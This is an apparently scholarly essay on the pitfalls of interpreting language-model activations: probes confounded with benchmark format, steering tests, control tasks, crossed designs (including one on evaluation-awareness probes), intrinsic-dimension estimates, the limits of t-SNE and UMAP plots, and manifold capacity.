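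With 650 to 750 items, however, 42.5% is about five standard errors above chance, so the written reasoning differs between benchmarks in a way the descriptions partly capture. How much it differs is unclear, because nobody knows how high the score would be for texts that are plainly deductive, inductive or abductive. If the method recognised such texts only half the time, 42.5% would be a large effect. The excess over chance could also come from topic instead of reasoning. A text about a logic puzzle may resemble a description that mentions syllogisms, however the model solved the puzzle.

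### The steering test

The second analysis is causal and uses steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it generates text. The experimenters added a vector at layer 32, pointing from one group's centre towards another's, and counted how many previously wrong answers became right. They repeated this with 20 random directions, using vectors of the same length.

Steering along the line between the centres corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions. The test used at most 15 items, and the percentages are consistent with 6 of 15 and 95 of 300. The reported p-value is (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.286, meaning that five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one.

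This test could easily have missed a real effect. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the targeted direction had to beat all 20 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. If each item responds independently and random directions correct 31.7% of items, a targeted direction would beat all 20 about 10% of the time if its true correction rate were 40%, about 29% of the time at 50%, and about 56% of the time at 60%. The paper lists the small scale as a limitation.

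It's also unclear why pushing a model from one type of reasoning towards another should correct its mistakes. Even random vectors corrected almost a third of them, about what one would expect if the disturbance made the model drop its wrong answer to a four-option question and pick one of the other three at random. A more direct measure is how often the model's reasoning changed type. The paper describes this rate as comparable for targeted and random directions, but gives no figures.

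In a related test, the experimenters added two vectors at once, each targeting a different type of reasoning. The model's output became incoherent every time, as it did with pairs of random vectors. If every disturbance of this size makes the output incoherent, the test cannot show whether some directions matter more than others.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already asked, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, whether a successful probe reveals something about the activations or has only learned the task itself. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predict each word's part of speech, choosing among 45 tags.

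For comparison, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be tagged as a verb, for example. A probe can solve this control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's success on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since it could also memorise most of the control task. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 and 31.4 points).

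*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control task is unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. Pure memorisation is therefore the best solution to the control task, which means it differs from the real task in more than whether the labels are meaningful.

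High selectivity does not rule out a confound either, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, treats it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property. If we shuffled the labels of the 750 reasoning items at random, the probe's accuracy on held-out items should fall to about 33%. Its selectivity would then be about 67 points, even though the type of reasoning is perfectly confounded with the benchmark. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* uses a permutation test of this kind. The test's p-value, below 0.0002, shows that the groups differ but not what causes the difference.

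A control task can detect a confound if its random labels depend on the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) contains two such controls. Its probes predict whether a vector taken from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer when the experimenters insert it into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a vector's position.

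One control assigns one random label to all vectors from the same position, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying the position. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These probes therefore distinguish successful vectors from unsuccessful ones at the same position.

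The same controls would expose the problem in the reasoning experiment. If we give each benchmark a single random label, a probe can predict it as easily as the real one, so the selectivity is zero. Shuffling the real labels within each benchmark changes nothing, because all the items in a benchmark have the same label, so the selectivity is again zero. The second control worked for the reasoning vectors only because successes and failures both occurred at each position.

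### Crossing the source with the label

To separate the two explanations, researchers need items in which source and label vary independently. Suppose that along some direction in the activation cloud, a change from exam format to story format adds 5 units and a change from deduction to abduction adds 1. The average activations would then be:

| | Exam format | Story format |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0 | 5 |
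| Abduction | 1 | 6 |

An experiment that takes deduction only from exams and abduction only from stories would find averages of 0 and 6. The difference could come from format alone, reasoning alone, or both. With all four averages, we can compare within each column, which gives a difference of 1 for reasoning, and within each row, which gives a difference of 5 for format.

Residual analysis also works in this design if the four cells contain equal numbers of items. Subtracting each format's average (0.5 and 5.5) leaves −0.5 for deduction and 0.5 for abduction in both formats. This removes the difference due to format and keeps the difference of 1 due to reasoning.

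The cells don't have to be equal, but erasing format removes more information about reasoning when the two are more strongly associated. He and colleagues define the association as a difference between two shares, which here would be the share of abduction among the stories minus its share among the exams. It is 0 in a balanced design and 1 when format and reasoning coincide. Suppose a linear score ranks an abductive item above a deductive one 98% of the time within each format. Under their formula, which assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread, the score after erasure would rank an abductive story above a deductive exam question 85% of the time at an association of 0.5, 58% at 0.9 and 50%, or chance, at 1.

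Even a few exceptions to the association allow some comparison. He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays in which a chest tube usually accompanied a collapsed lung, with an association of about 0.77. Only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, but their second erasure method could still separate the two, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost under LEACE.

Researchers can also balance a dataset by choosing which items to include. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares this approach with confound regression in a study where participants' sex and recruitment site were confounds. The approach requires some participants in every combination of sex, site and alcohol misuse. It would not work for the 750 reasoning items, because they include no deductive stories or abductive exam questions.

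#### A crossed design for evaluation awareness

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran a crossed experiment on a similar question. Earlier researchers had trained probes to distinguish test questions from ordinary user requests, and took the probes' success as evidence that language models recognise when someone is evaluating them. But test questions usually have a fixed layout, such as multiple choice, while ordinary requests are informal.

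Devbunova collected prompts for all four combinations of context and format. A language model rewrote ordinary user prompts as benchmark questions to fill one cell, and opening lines from MuTual, a set of test dialogues, served as informal evaluation prompts. She trained one probe on benchmark questions and ordinary user prompts alone, and another on all four kinds. The benchmark questions were typically about twice as long as the user prompts, so she selected user prompts to match their lengths. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

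| Prompts | Context | Trained on two kinds | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Informal dialogue lines | evaluation | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user prompts | deployment | 0% | 0% |
| User prompts in benchmark format | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise the benchmark format. It classified almost all the reformatted user prompts as evaluation and none of the informal evaluation prompts. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formal language.

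The second probe's result is weaker evidence that the model represents evaluation as such, because context still coincides with the collection the prompts came from. All the deployment prompts began as user prompts from one collection, and all the evaluation prompts came from other datasets. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the probe as recovering a genuine context signal, but a probe trained on all four kinds of prompt could learn to recognise those collections. Devbunova tested it on further prompts from the same collections. She also notes that the dialogue lines only approximate informal evaluation. A stricter test would train the probe on some collections and test it on others.

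#### What a crossed test of reasoning would need

To study types of reasoning, experimenters could write several questions about the same passage, such as one about what must be true and one about what would best explain an event. They could then present each question both as an exam item and as part of a story, train a probe on one format, and test it on the other. Sahoo and colleagues recommend benchmarks with identical formats and suggest probing for subtypes of reasoning within a single benchmark such as LogiQA.

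Even then, the wording of a question would still indicate which type of reasoning it requires, so a probe might detect phrases such as "must be true". To check, researchers can train a classifier on the text alone and compare its performance with the probe's.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) makes such a comparison, using probes that predict from a model's activations which capabilities a request requires. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached 79.1% accuracy, while classifiers that used only the text reached about 62%. The probes could therefore use information in the activations that these classifiers could not get from the text. A stronger text classifier might narrow the gap, since the model computes its activations from the same text.

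### Length and genre as confounds of dimension

The residual analysis can't show what causes most of the difference in dimension between the three groups. Subtracting the same vector from every item in a group shifts the group without changing the distances between its items, so the TwoNN estimate stays the same. Regressing out response length could change those distances slightly, but only along one direction. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* also attributes the differences in dimension and curvature to format, but that claim needs separate evidence.

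There is some evidence that the kind of text affects dimension. In *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025) measured the dimension of the cloud formed by each text's tokens in a large collection, mainly using an estimator based on minimum spanning trees. Scientific and technical texts had average dimensions of 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and essays, opinion pieces and fiction 9 to 10.5. The order was nearly the same in all three models tested.

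Wording and difficulty also affected the estimates. Texts with a more varied vocabulary had higher estimates, and texts that repeated words from one sentence to the next had lower ones. In a collection written at three levels of difficulty, elementary texts averaged 9.5 and advanced ones 12.5. Spelling alone can also change the estimate, since shuffling the inner letters of each word raised the median for one model from 8.7 to 11.2.

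Text length is another confound. Dimension estimates varied widely for texts shorter than about 150 tokens, so Pedashenko and colleagues excluded those texts. Length can also create a misleading correlation between dimension and another quantity. In their data, a text's dimension correlated with the model's total prediction error on it, but the correlation became weak once they divided the error by the number of tokens.

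These numbers can't be compared directly with those for the three reasoning groups, which have one vector per prompt instead of one per token. Pedashenko and colleagues' median for Qwen3-14B was about 10, far below the 20.6 to 33.6 reported for the reasoning groups. TwoNN also agreed least with the other estimators they compared. Still, the three benchmarks differ in genre and probably in length, and the everyday stories of αNLI had the highest estimate, as fiction did among single texts.

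Genre could also affect the dimension of a group of prompts through how varied the texts are. If LogiQA's passages follow a few recurring patterns while αNLI's stories cover many unrelated situations, the αNLI prompts would vary in more ways, whatever reasoning they required. Researchers could test this by estimating the dimension of two deductive benchmarks from different genres, using equal numbers of prompts of similar length. If the two estimates differed by about 8, the gap of 7.9 between the deductive and inductive groups would not be evidence of a difference in reasoning.

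## What a UMAP or t-SNE plot can show

Sahoo and colleagues' UMAP plot showed the prompts from their three benchmarks as three clean clusters. Researchers often treat such plots as evidence about a network. *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction* (Draganov and Dohn, 2024) lists 45 articles that used UMAP or t-SNE plots to check whether a network had learned the right features. Because of how the two algorithms work, a plot gives some evidence that the inputs form separate groups, very little about how far apart the groups are, and none about why they differ. Three clusters alone therefore don't establish that the groups are far apart or that the network processes each one differently.

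### How t-SNE makes a plot

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) converts distances into weights that express how strongly two points count as neighbours. It then looks for an arrangement of points on a page that has similar weights. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the formulas, which amount to four steps:

1. For a point i, every other point j gets the weight exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them. Dividing by the sum makes the weights around i add up to 1.
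2. The algorithm chooses σ separately for each point so that the weights have a set perplexity. Perplexity is a soft count of neighbours. If 30 neighbours share the weight equally, it is 30.
3. The weight that i assigns to j usually differs from the one that j assigns to i, so the algorithm averages the two.
4. Each pair of points on the page gets a weight proportional to 1/(1 + r²), where r is their distance on the page. The algorithm moves the points in small steps to bring these weights closer to those from step 3. A pair moves together if its weight on the page is too low, and apart if it is too high.

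Choosing σ for each point removes differences in density. If points are typically 1 apart in one group and 100 apart in another, σ will be about a hundred times larger in the second group, and the weights will be the same. Both groups therefore appear at about the same size in the plot.

The function 1/(1 + r²) falls slowly as the distance r on the page grows, which widens the gaps between groups. Two points must be about 10 units apart for their weight to drop to a hundredth of its value at zero distance. With a bell curve of standard deviation 1, about 3 units would be enough.

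The process stops at an arrangement that no small move improves, and many such arrangements can exist. *Statistical embedding* (2021) notes that t-SNE starts from random positions by default, so the random seed can affect where each group ends up.

### How UMAP makes a plot

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) from a theory of manifolds, but they explain that in practice, like t-SNE, it computes weights between neighbouring points and then arranges the resulting graph on a page.

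The algorithm links each point to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 15 as the usual default. If ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, then a neighbour at distance d gets the weight

w = exp(−(d − ρ)/σ).

The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. The algorithm sets σ separately for each point so that the weights of its k nearest neighbours add up to log₂ k, which is 3.9 for 15 neighbours. With four neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0, the weights must add up to 2, so σ is 0.375 and the weights are 1, 0.59, 0.34 and 0.07.

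UMAP may give the link from one point to another a different weight than the link back. It combines the two weights, a and b, into a + b − ab, the probability that at least one of two independent links exists.

UMAP normally starts from a spectral layout, which it computes from the graph. It then repeatedly samples links, choosing strong ones more often, and pulls the two linked points together. After each pull, it pushes one of the two away from a few randomly chosen points. The random seed therefore affects a UMAP plot mainly through this sampling. Draganov and Dohn cite work showing that the sampling changes which arrangements the algorithm favours, so UMAP does not optimise quite the same objective that McInnes and colleagues state.

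In UMAP, the number of neighbours, k, sets the scale of the plot. According to McInnes and colleagues, a small k preserves fine detail but tends to break the graph into disconnected pieces, while a large k captures broad structure and averages out anything smaller than the neighbourhood. The minimum distance determines how tightly points can pack together. McInnes and colleagues regard this setting as essentially aesthetic, so how tight a cluster looks is partly a stylistic choice.

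If no links join two groups, nothing pulls them together, so the gap between them depends on their starting positions and on how far the random pushes drive them apart. The links contain no information about how far apart the groups were in the original data.

### The same t-SNE plot from weakly separated groups

Bergam and colleagues prove that adding a constant C to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's output unchanged. The weight exp(−d²/2σ²) becomes exp(−C/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²). The first factor is the same for all of a point's neighbours, so it cancels in step 1 when the algorithm divides by the sum of the weights. The same σ still gives the right perplexity, and the later steps don't change.

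One way to build such a dataset is to give each point its own new coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

Adding a constant to every squared distance can nearly eliminate the separation between groups, as measured by the silhouette score. Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart, which gives a silhouette score of 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10 and 10.4 and lowers the score to 0.04. t-SNE can't distinguish the two datasets. Bergam and colleagues show that a plot with a perfect score of 1, in which each of two groups shrinks to a single point, can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

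They also tried this on real data, the gene activity of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. They built an "impostor" dataset in which all the distances were nearly equal, and its t-SNE plot was hard to tell apart from the original's. Researchers often reduce data to a few dozen principal components before running t-SNE. This breaks the exact invariance, but in tests on 1,000 artificial points, datasets with very different separation still produced similar plots.

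The clusters in the impostor's plot still reflect real structure in its data. The impostor keeps the order of all the distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours. If one builds it by adding coordinates, any flat boundary that separated the groups still does, because the original coordinates remain. In many dimensions, groups can also have a silhouette score near zero and be classified almost perfectly, as in the earlier example of two round groups. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that t-SNE's invariance may help filter out high-dimensional noise, which also adds a nearly constant amount to every squared distance. Their theorem shows that a t-SNE plot cannot reveal how strongly groups are separated, but it does not show that the groups are absent.

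#### Nearly equal distances and a single added point

Bergam and colleagues also prove that any plot t-SNE can produce can come from a dataset arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart and so form no groups. Clusters in a t-SNE plot therefore don't prove that the data has distinct groups. In a demonstration with 200 points, they changed the squared distances by at most about 1% and got very different plots.

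Independent noise in 4,096 coordinates makes squared distances vary by about 2%, so changes of 1% could easily go unnoticed in an activation cloud. But Bergam and colleagues designed their changes to produce particular pictures, and random noise is very unlikely to contain the same pattern. Their result shows that a t-SNE plot can depend on tiny differences in distance, but it doesn't show that t-SNE plots usually contain false clusters.

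A plot can also fail to show groups that exist. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared. In so many dimensions, points are about √2 times as far from one another as from the centre, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and received much of the weight that t-SNE gives to their neighbours. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. Adding the point hardly changed a plot of the first two principal components.

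Researchers might add such a point by accident, for instance by including a group's average vector as a reference. Activation clouds can also contain natural hubs, like those Nielsen and colleagues found in language models, and these might have a milder effect.

### What UMAP does with the same data

UMAP does not have t-SNE's exact invariance, so Bergam and colleagues tested it separately. The blood cells and their impostor gave qualitatively similar UMAP plots, although the clusters changed position. The 200 nearly equidistant points again produced very different plots. Adding a single point changed the plot less than it did in t-SNE, but adding several could change the clusters' shapes considerably.

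Adding a constant c to every distance (not to its square) leaves UMAP's graph exactly the same. The weight formula uses the difference d − ρ, which does not change because d becomes d + c and ρ becomes ρ + c. The order of the distances also stays the same, so each point keeps its nearest neighbours, and the same σ still makes the weights add up to log₂ k. UMAP computes the layout from this graph, so the same random seed gives the same plot.

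This applies to real sets of points, because for any set of points there is another whose distances are all larger by c. The new squared distance is d² + 2cd + c². Each of the three terms is itself the squared distance in some set of points, and concatenating the coordinates of the three sets adds the squared distances. The argument fails if two points coincide, because ρ is the smallest distance above zero. It could also fail in a program that sets a lower limit on σ, when c is very large.

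The formula also explains why the blood-cell impostor looked so similar in UMAP. When C is large, √(d² + C) is approximately √C + d²/(2√C). UMAP subtracts the constant part, and σ absorbs the factor 2√C, so the weights depend on d² − ρ² instead of d − ρ. This makes little difference for the four neighbours in the earlier example:

| Data | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
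| Original distances | 1 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 10 added to every distance | 1 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 100 added to every squared distance | 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Adding 10 to every distance leaves the UMAP plot unchanged but lowers the neighbour ratio from 1.2 to 1.018. If these ratios were typical of the cloud, the TwoNN estimate of dimension would rise from 5.5 to about 55. Schulte and Rügamer found roughly this kind of change in the early layers of language models, so UMAP plots of two such layers could look alike even though their dimension estimates differ greatly.

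Draganov and Dohn give simpler examples of what a UMAP plot can hide. They compared a flat sheet of points in three dimensions, the same sheet with a line of points sticking out at a right angle, and the sheet with heavy-tailed noise in the third dimension. The UMAP plots of all three were much the same, while principal component analysis showed the differences. However, adding 10 or 20 points to the surface of a Swiss roll changed the UMAP plot substantially, although the shape of the surface was the same.

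#### Distant points

Both algorithms also hide outliers. In UMAP, even the most isolated point has a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour, which pulls it towards the rest. In t-SNE, the weights around each point add up to 1 before averaging, however far away its neighbours are. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, the gap between one point and the rest of a t-SNE plot can't be more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In practice, the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width.

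One example used 5,050 points from a record of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. t-SNE mixed the fraudulent points with the others, while principal component analysis kept most of them apart. UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside the clusters, whereas t-SNE usually left them at the edges. An activation vector in the middle of a UMAP cluster may therefore come from an unusual input and lie far from every group in the original space.

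### Evidence that plotted groups are real

Despite these failures, theory gives good reason to expect real groups to appear in a plot. Bergam and colleagues credit Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) with proving that t-SNE draws separate clusters when the data consist of round groups that are far enough apart. The proof by Arora and colleagues covers a broad class of distributions, including Gaussians. In its early phase, t-SNE temporarily strengthens the attraction between points. Cai and Ma (2022) proved that this phase becomes equivalent to spectral clustering, an established method for finding groups, as the dataset grows.

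These theorems assume that the data contains groups and conclude that the plot shows clusters. A researcher with a plot needs to infer groups from clusters, and the theorems don't establish how often clusters appear when there are no groups. They also don't cover weakly separated groups. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real datasets with clear groups that t-SNE failed to show, even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet the conditions of Arora and colleagues' theorem.

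A plot can also show clusters in data that has no groups. McInnes and colleagues sampled points uniformly at random from a cube and plotted them with UMAP, using different numbers of neighbours. With few neighbours, UMAP turned random unevenness in the sample into apparent structure. The risk is greatest when a researcher chooses a small number of neighbours because it gives the cleanest picture.

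#### The dispute in single-cell biology

Biologists disagree about the same kind of evidence. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells, and often look for cell types in a t-SNE or UMAP plot. One of McInnes and colleagues' test datasets has 26,774 measurements for each of 20,921 mouse cells, and the plot reduces each cell's measurements to two coordinates.

*The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argues that UMAP and t-SNE plots are unreliable for exploring data. Bergam and colleagues summarise the paper's evidence as showing that both methods heavily distort distances and often misrepresent neighbourhoods and clusters. Defenders reply that the plots preserve cluster structure and so help researchers explore their data.

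The plot of the blood-cell impostor shows the same groups as the plot of the real cells, even though it distorts distances more, so distorted distances alone don't refute the defenders. Misrepresented neighbourhoods are a more serious problem, because the two algorithms try to preserve neighbourhoods.

Some of this misrepresentation is unavoidable. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by the same team that any method of drawing data in a fixed number of dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets. Hubs show why, because on a flat page a point can be among the ten nearest neighbours of at most 60 others. Six 60-degree wedges centred on the point cover the page. If a wedge held more than ten of those others, the one farthest from the centre would be closer to all the rest than to the centre, so the centre could not be among its ten nearest neighbours. The hubs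 that Nielsen and colleagues counted in language models were among the ten nearest neighbours of at least a hundred points, so no flat plot can show them correctly.

A more moderate defence is that a plot can suggest groups a researcher had not thought of, which the researcher can then test in the original space. Without that test, the plot is weaker evidence.

### Reading a network's computation from a plot

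Draganov and Dohn tested whether people could judge from plots how well a network had learned. They trained an image classifier slowly on MNIST's handwritten digits and plotted the activations of its last convolutional layer with t-SNE and UMAP at four points during training. The network classified 72% of digits correctly at one of these points and more than 90% at the other three. They asked colleagues in their department to pick the plots of the least accurate network.

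The colleagues correctly picked the worst network about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The plots therefore contained some information about accuracy, but not enough to identify the worst network reliably, even though its error rate was at least roughly three times the others'. Draganov and Dohn don't report how many people took part, so the one-half figure is only a rough indication.

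The test also shows that groups a network could separate may look mixed in a plot. In 1,000 dimensions, a flat boundary almost perfectly separates the two round groups with a separation ratio of 0.2. But with 200 points in each group, about a quarter of a point's 15 nearest neighbours would come from the other group, so a plot based on those neighbours would probably blur the two groups together.

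A plot gives even less evidence about why groups differ. Neither algorithm uses labels, which only determine the colours of the points. With Sahoo and colleagues' prompts, colouring by type of reasoning or by benchmark gives the same picture, because the two labels coincide. In a crossed design, where each type of reasoning appears in each format, a researcher could colour the same plot by format and then by reasoning, and compare the two. But if format affects the activations five times as strongly as reasoning does, the plot may show only the formats, even if the activations also contain information about reasoning.

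### Checks in the original space

The most direct way to check a plot is to look at the original vectors. *Emblaze* (2022), which describes a tool for comparing such plots, reports interviews with people who analyse learned representations. Several were sceptical of judging a model by how tightly clustered its plot looked. Five of them instead examined the nearest neighbours of selected points in the original high-dimensional space.

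*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports UMAP plots of hidden states from the language model LLaMa in which some outliers from two text samples lay almost on top of one another, even though their original vectors had low similarity. The plots used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so unusually large activations could not explain the overlap. The paper leaves open whether poor settings caused it.

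Draganov and Dohn found that a modified version of locally linear embedding, an older method that describes each point as a weighted average of its neighbours, produces plots almost indistinguishable from UMAP's. They infer that points close together in a UMAP plot should share many of their original neighbours. They have not proved this, and the LLaMa outliers are a counterexample. It is therefore safer to check the original neighbours of any particular pair of points before relying on their closeness in the plot.

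#### Repeated seeds and settings

Rerunning the algorithm with a different random seed tests whether a pattern depends on chance in the layout. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* includes this check because a reviewer raised the issue. The patterns for GPT-2 were very stable, and the paper's main conclusion held across runs. However, the outliers in the LLaMa plots were harder to explain, and tuning the settings was partly trial and error.

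Stability across seeds is weak evidence that a pattern is real. UMAP normally starts every run from the same spectral layout, which makes similar results more likely. Every seed also uses the same neighbour graph, so a cluster caused by uneven sampling can reappear in every run. Drawing a new sample of inputs is a stronger test because it changes the graph.

Changing the number of neighbours is also a more demanding test. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) plots 260,000 vectors, each made up of 16 measurements from a language model. It varies the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, by keeping one point in eight and using 1,000 neighbours. It also varies the minimum distance, and dismisses as spurious any pattern that does not appear in all the plots. This is a good guard against false clusters, but it could also reject real ones, since a group of 500 points may disappear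 when each neighbourhood contains 8,000.

#### Data without groups

A null comparison can show how much clustering the procedure creates by itself. One way is to sample as many points as in the real data from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, then plot them with the same settings. The Gaussian is stretched in the same directions as the real data but has no gaps. If its plot also breaks into clumps, similar clumps in the real plot are not evidence of groups.

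Shuffling the labels can show whether the clusters match the labels better than chance, but it is not a substitute, because it recolours the points without changing the clusters.

#### Precision and recall

When a plot fails to show an expected group, the cause could be the weights on the links between neighbouring points, or the layout. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, propose two scores for checking the weights before the algorithm computes the layout. A point's precision is the share of its total link weight that goes to points with the same label. Its recall is the share of all points with that label that it is linked to.

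If precision is low, the neighbour graph mixes the labels, and we shouldn't expect any layout of that graph to separate them. If both scores are high but the plot shows no groups, the problem is in the layout. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also use the scores to choose settings, since computing them is quicker than drawing and inspecting many plots.

Precision needs to be compared with its value under random labels, which is about one third for three equal groups and one half for two. In the example of two blurred groups in 1,000 dimensions, precision would be roughly three quarters, which is well above chance but too low to expect a clean plot. Precision also tends to rise as the number of neighbours falls, because a point's closest neighbours are the most likely to share its label. Choosing the setting with the highest precision would therefore favour very small neighbourhoods, which can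 produce false clusters.

Recall counteracts this, but its value depends on group size. With 15 neighbours per point, a UMAP graph has on average at most 30 links per point, because each link can count for both points it joins. In a group of 200, average recall therefore cannot exceed about 15%, even if every link is correct. A low value does not mean the group is missing, so recall is more useful for comparing settings on the same data than for judging a single plot.

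High precision, like the plot, can't distinguish a property from a label confounded with it. Precision depends only on the neighbour weights, so adding a constant to every distance in UMAP, or to every squared distance in t-SNE, doesn't change it. To find out how far apart two groups are, a researcher has to measure the original distances.

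## When geometric structure has been tied to what the network does

Even accurate distances between groups of activation vectors do not show whether the network would behave differently if the groups were closer together. Researchers have tried to connect geometry to behavior in two ways. One is a theory that uses the shape of each class's cloud of activations to calculate how many classes a linear readout can tell apart. The other is to change the activations along a curve or circle and check whether the output changes as expected.

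### Manifold capacity

The theory of manifold capacity comes from *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017). Suppose a layer has N neurons and its activations form one cloud for each of P input classes. Each class is randomly labelled plus or minus, and a labelling is separable if a flat boundary can put all the plus clouds on one side and all the minus clouds on the other. When N and P are large, there is a critical value of P/N, called the manifold capacity, below which almost every labelling is separable and above which almost none is.

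If every cloud is a single point, the capacity is 2, as in the earlier example of about 10,000 points in 5,000 coordinates. At the other extreme, each cloud fills an infinite flat space with D dimensions. A boundary can keep such a cloud on one side only by running parallel to it, which uses up D of the N directions for each cloud. In the remaining N − PD directions, each of the P clouds is a single point, so P can be at most 2(N − PD). Rearranging gives a capacity, P/N, of 2/(1 + 2D), or about 0.1 for D = 10.

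Real clouds lie between these extremes, and their capacity depends on a radius R and a dimension D. Both describe the cloud's anchor points, which are the points in the cloud or its convex hull that determine where the boundary lies. The anchor point changes when the other classes move or change labels, so R and D are defined over many random arrangements. R is the typical distance from the anchor points to the cloud's centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin. D measures how many directions the anchor points spread over.

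A boundary that suits all the other classes meets a given cloud at a random angle. In units where the cloud's centre is typically 1 away from such a boundary, the cloud extends about R√D towards it. A cloud with a radius of only 0.1 can therefore get in the way if it has 100 dimensions, because R√D is then 1. Its capacity is about 0.5 instead of 2. When R√D is well above 1, the theory gives a simple relation:

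capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D.

Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, measured both the dimension and the radius in AlexNet, using the roughly 100 highest-scoring images from each of 50 ImageNet categories. The dimension fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, and the radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The first two rows of the table apply the simple relation to rounded versions of these values. The other two rows show what would happen if only the dimension or only the radius fell.

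| Case | Dimension | Radius | Capacity | Classes per 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 80 | 1.4 | 0.019 | 19 |
| Last feature layer | 20 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 128 |
| Only the dimension falls | 20 | 1.4 | 0.076 | 76 |
| Only the radius falls | 80 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 32 |

The capacity rises almost sevenfold, mainly because the dimension falls. That fall alone would give about 60% of the final capacity. Cohen and colleagues found 55% in the last layers in their own version of this comparison. The starting capacity is close to 2/100, or 0.02, which is the value for classes made of 100 unrelated images each. The images of one category are therefore initially about as hard to separate from the rest as a random collection.

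D depends on the clouds' convex hulls, so it differs from the intrinsic dimension that TwoNN estimates. Even a curve can have a hull that extends in many directions. For small ellipsoids, D equals the participation ratio. Chung and colleagues give an example with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long, where D is about 14 when the ellipsoid is small. As the ellipsoid grows, even the short axes start to constrain the separating boundary, and D rises towards 200. A fall in a TwoNN estimate therefore doesn't imply a rise in capacity.

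#### Changing the clouds

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether radius and dimension explain the capacity or merely change along with it. They replaced each class's cloud with a ball of the same R and D, and the recalculated capacity agreed closely with the original, so the finer details of the clouds' shapes matter little. Enlarging the clouds around their centres lowered the capacity. Randomising the positions of the centres raised it by removing the correlations between the centres of related categories, which make random labellings harder to separate.

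These experiments changed recorded activations and recalculated the capacity, but did not put the changed activations back into the network. They therefore show what determines capacity, not what determines the network's output. The two are most closely related at the end of an image classifier, where the network itself applies a linear readout. Even there, the network needs only the correct category labels, while capacity is an average over random ones. In the middle layers, high capacity means that a linear readout could separate the classes, but the next layer may not use the directions that separate them.

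### Capacity while a language model reasons

Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured capacity in models that write out their reasoning. The main model, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, evaluated nested expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". Each expression forms a tree, and the model worked through its nodes in a fixed order. On trees with 31 nodes, writing out its reasoning raised the share of correct final answers from 59% to 99%.

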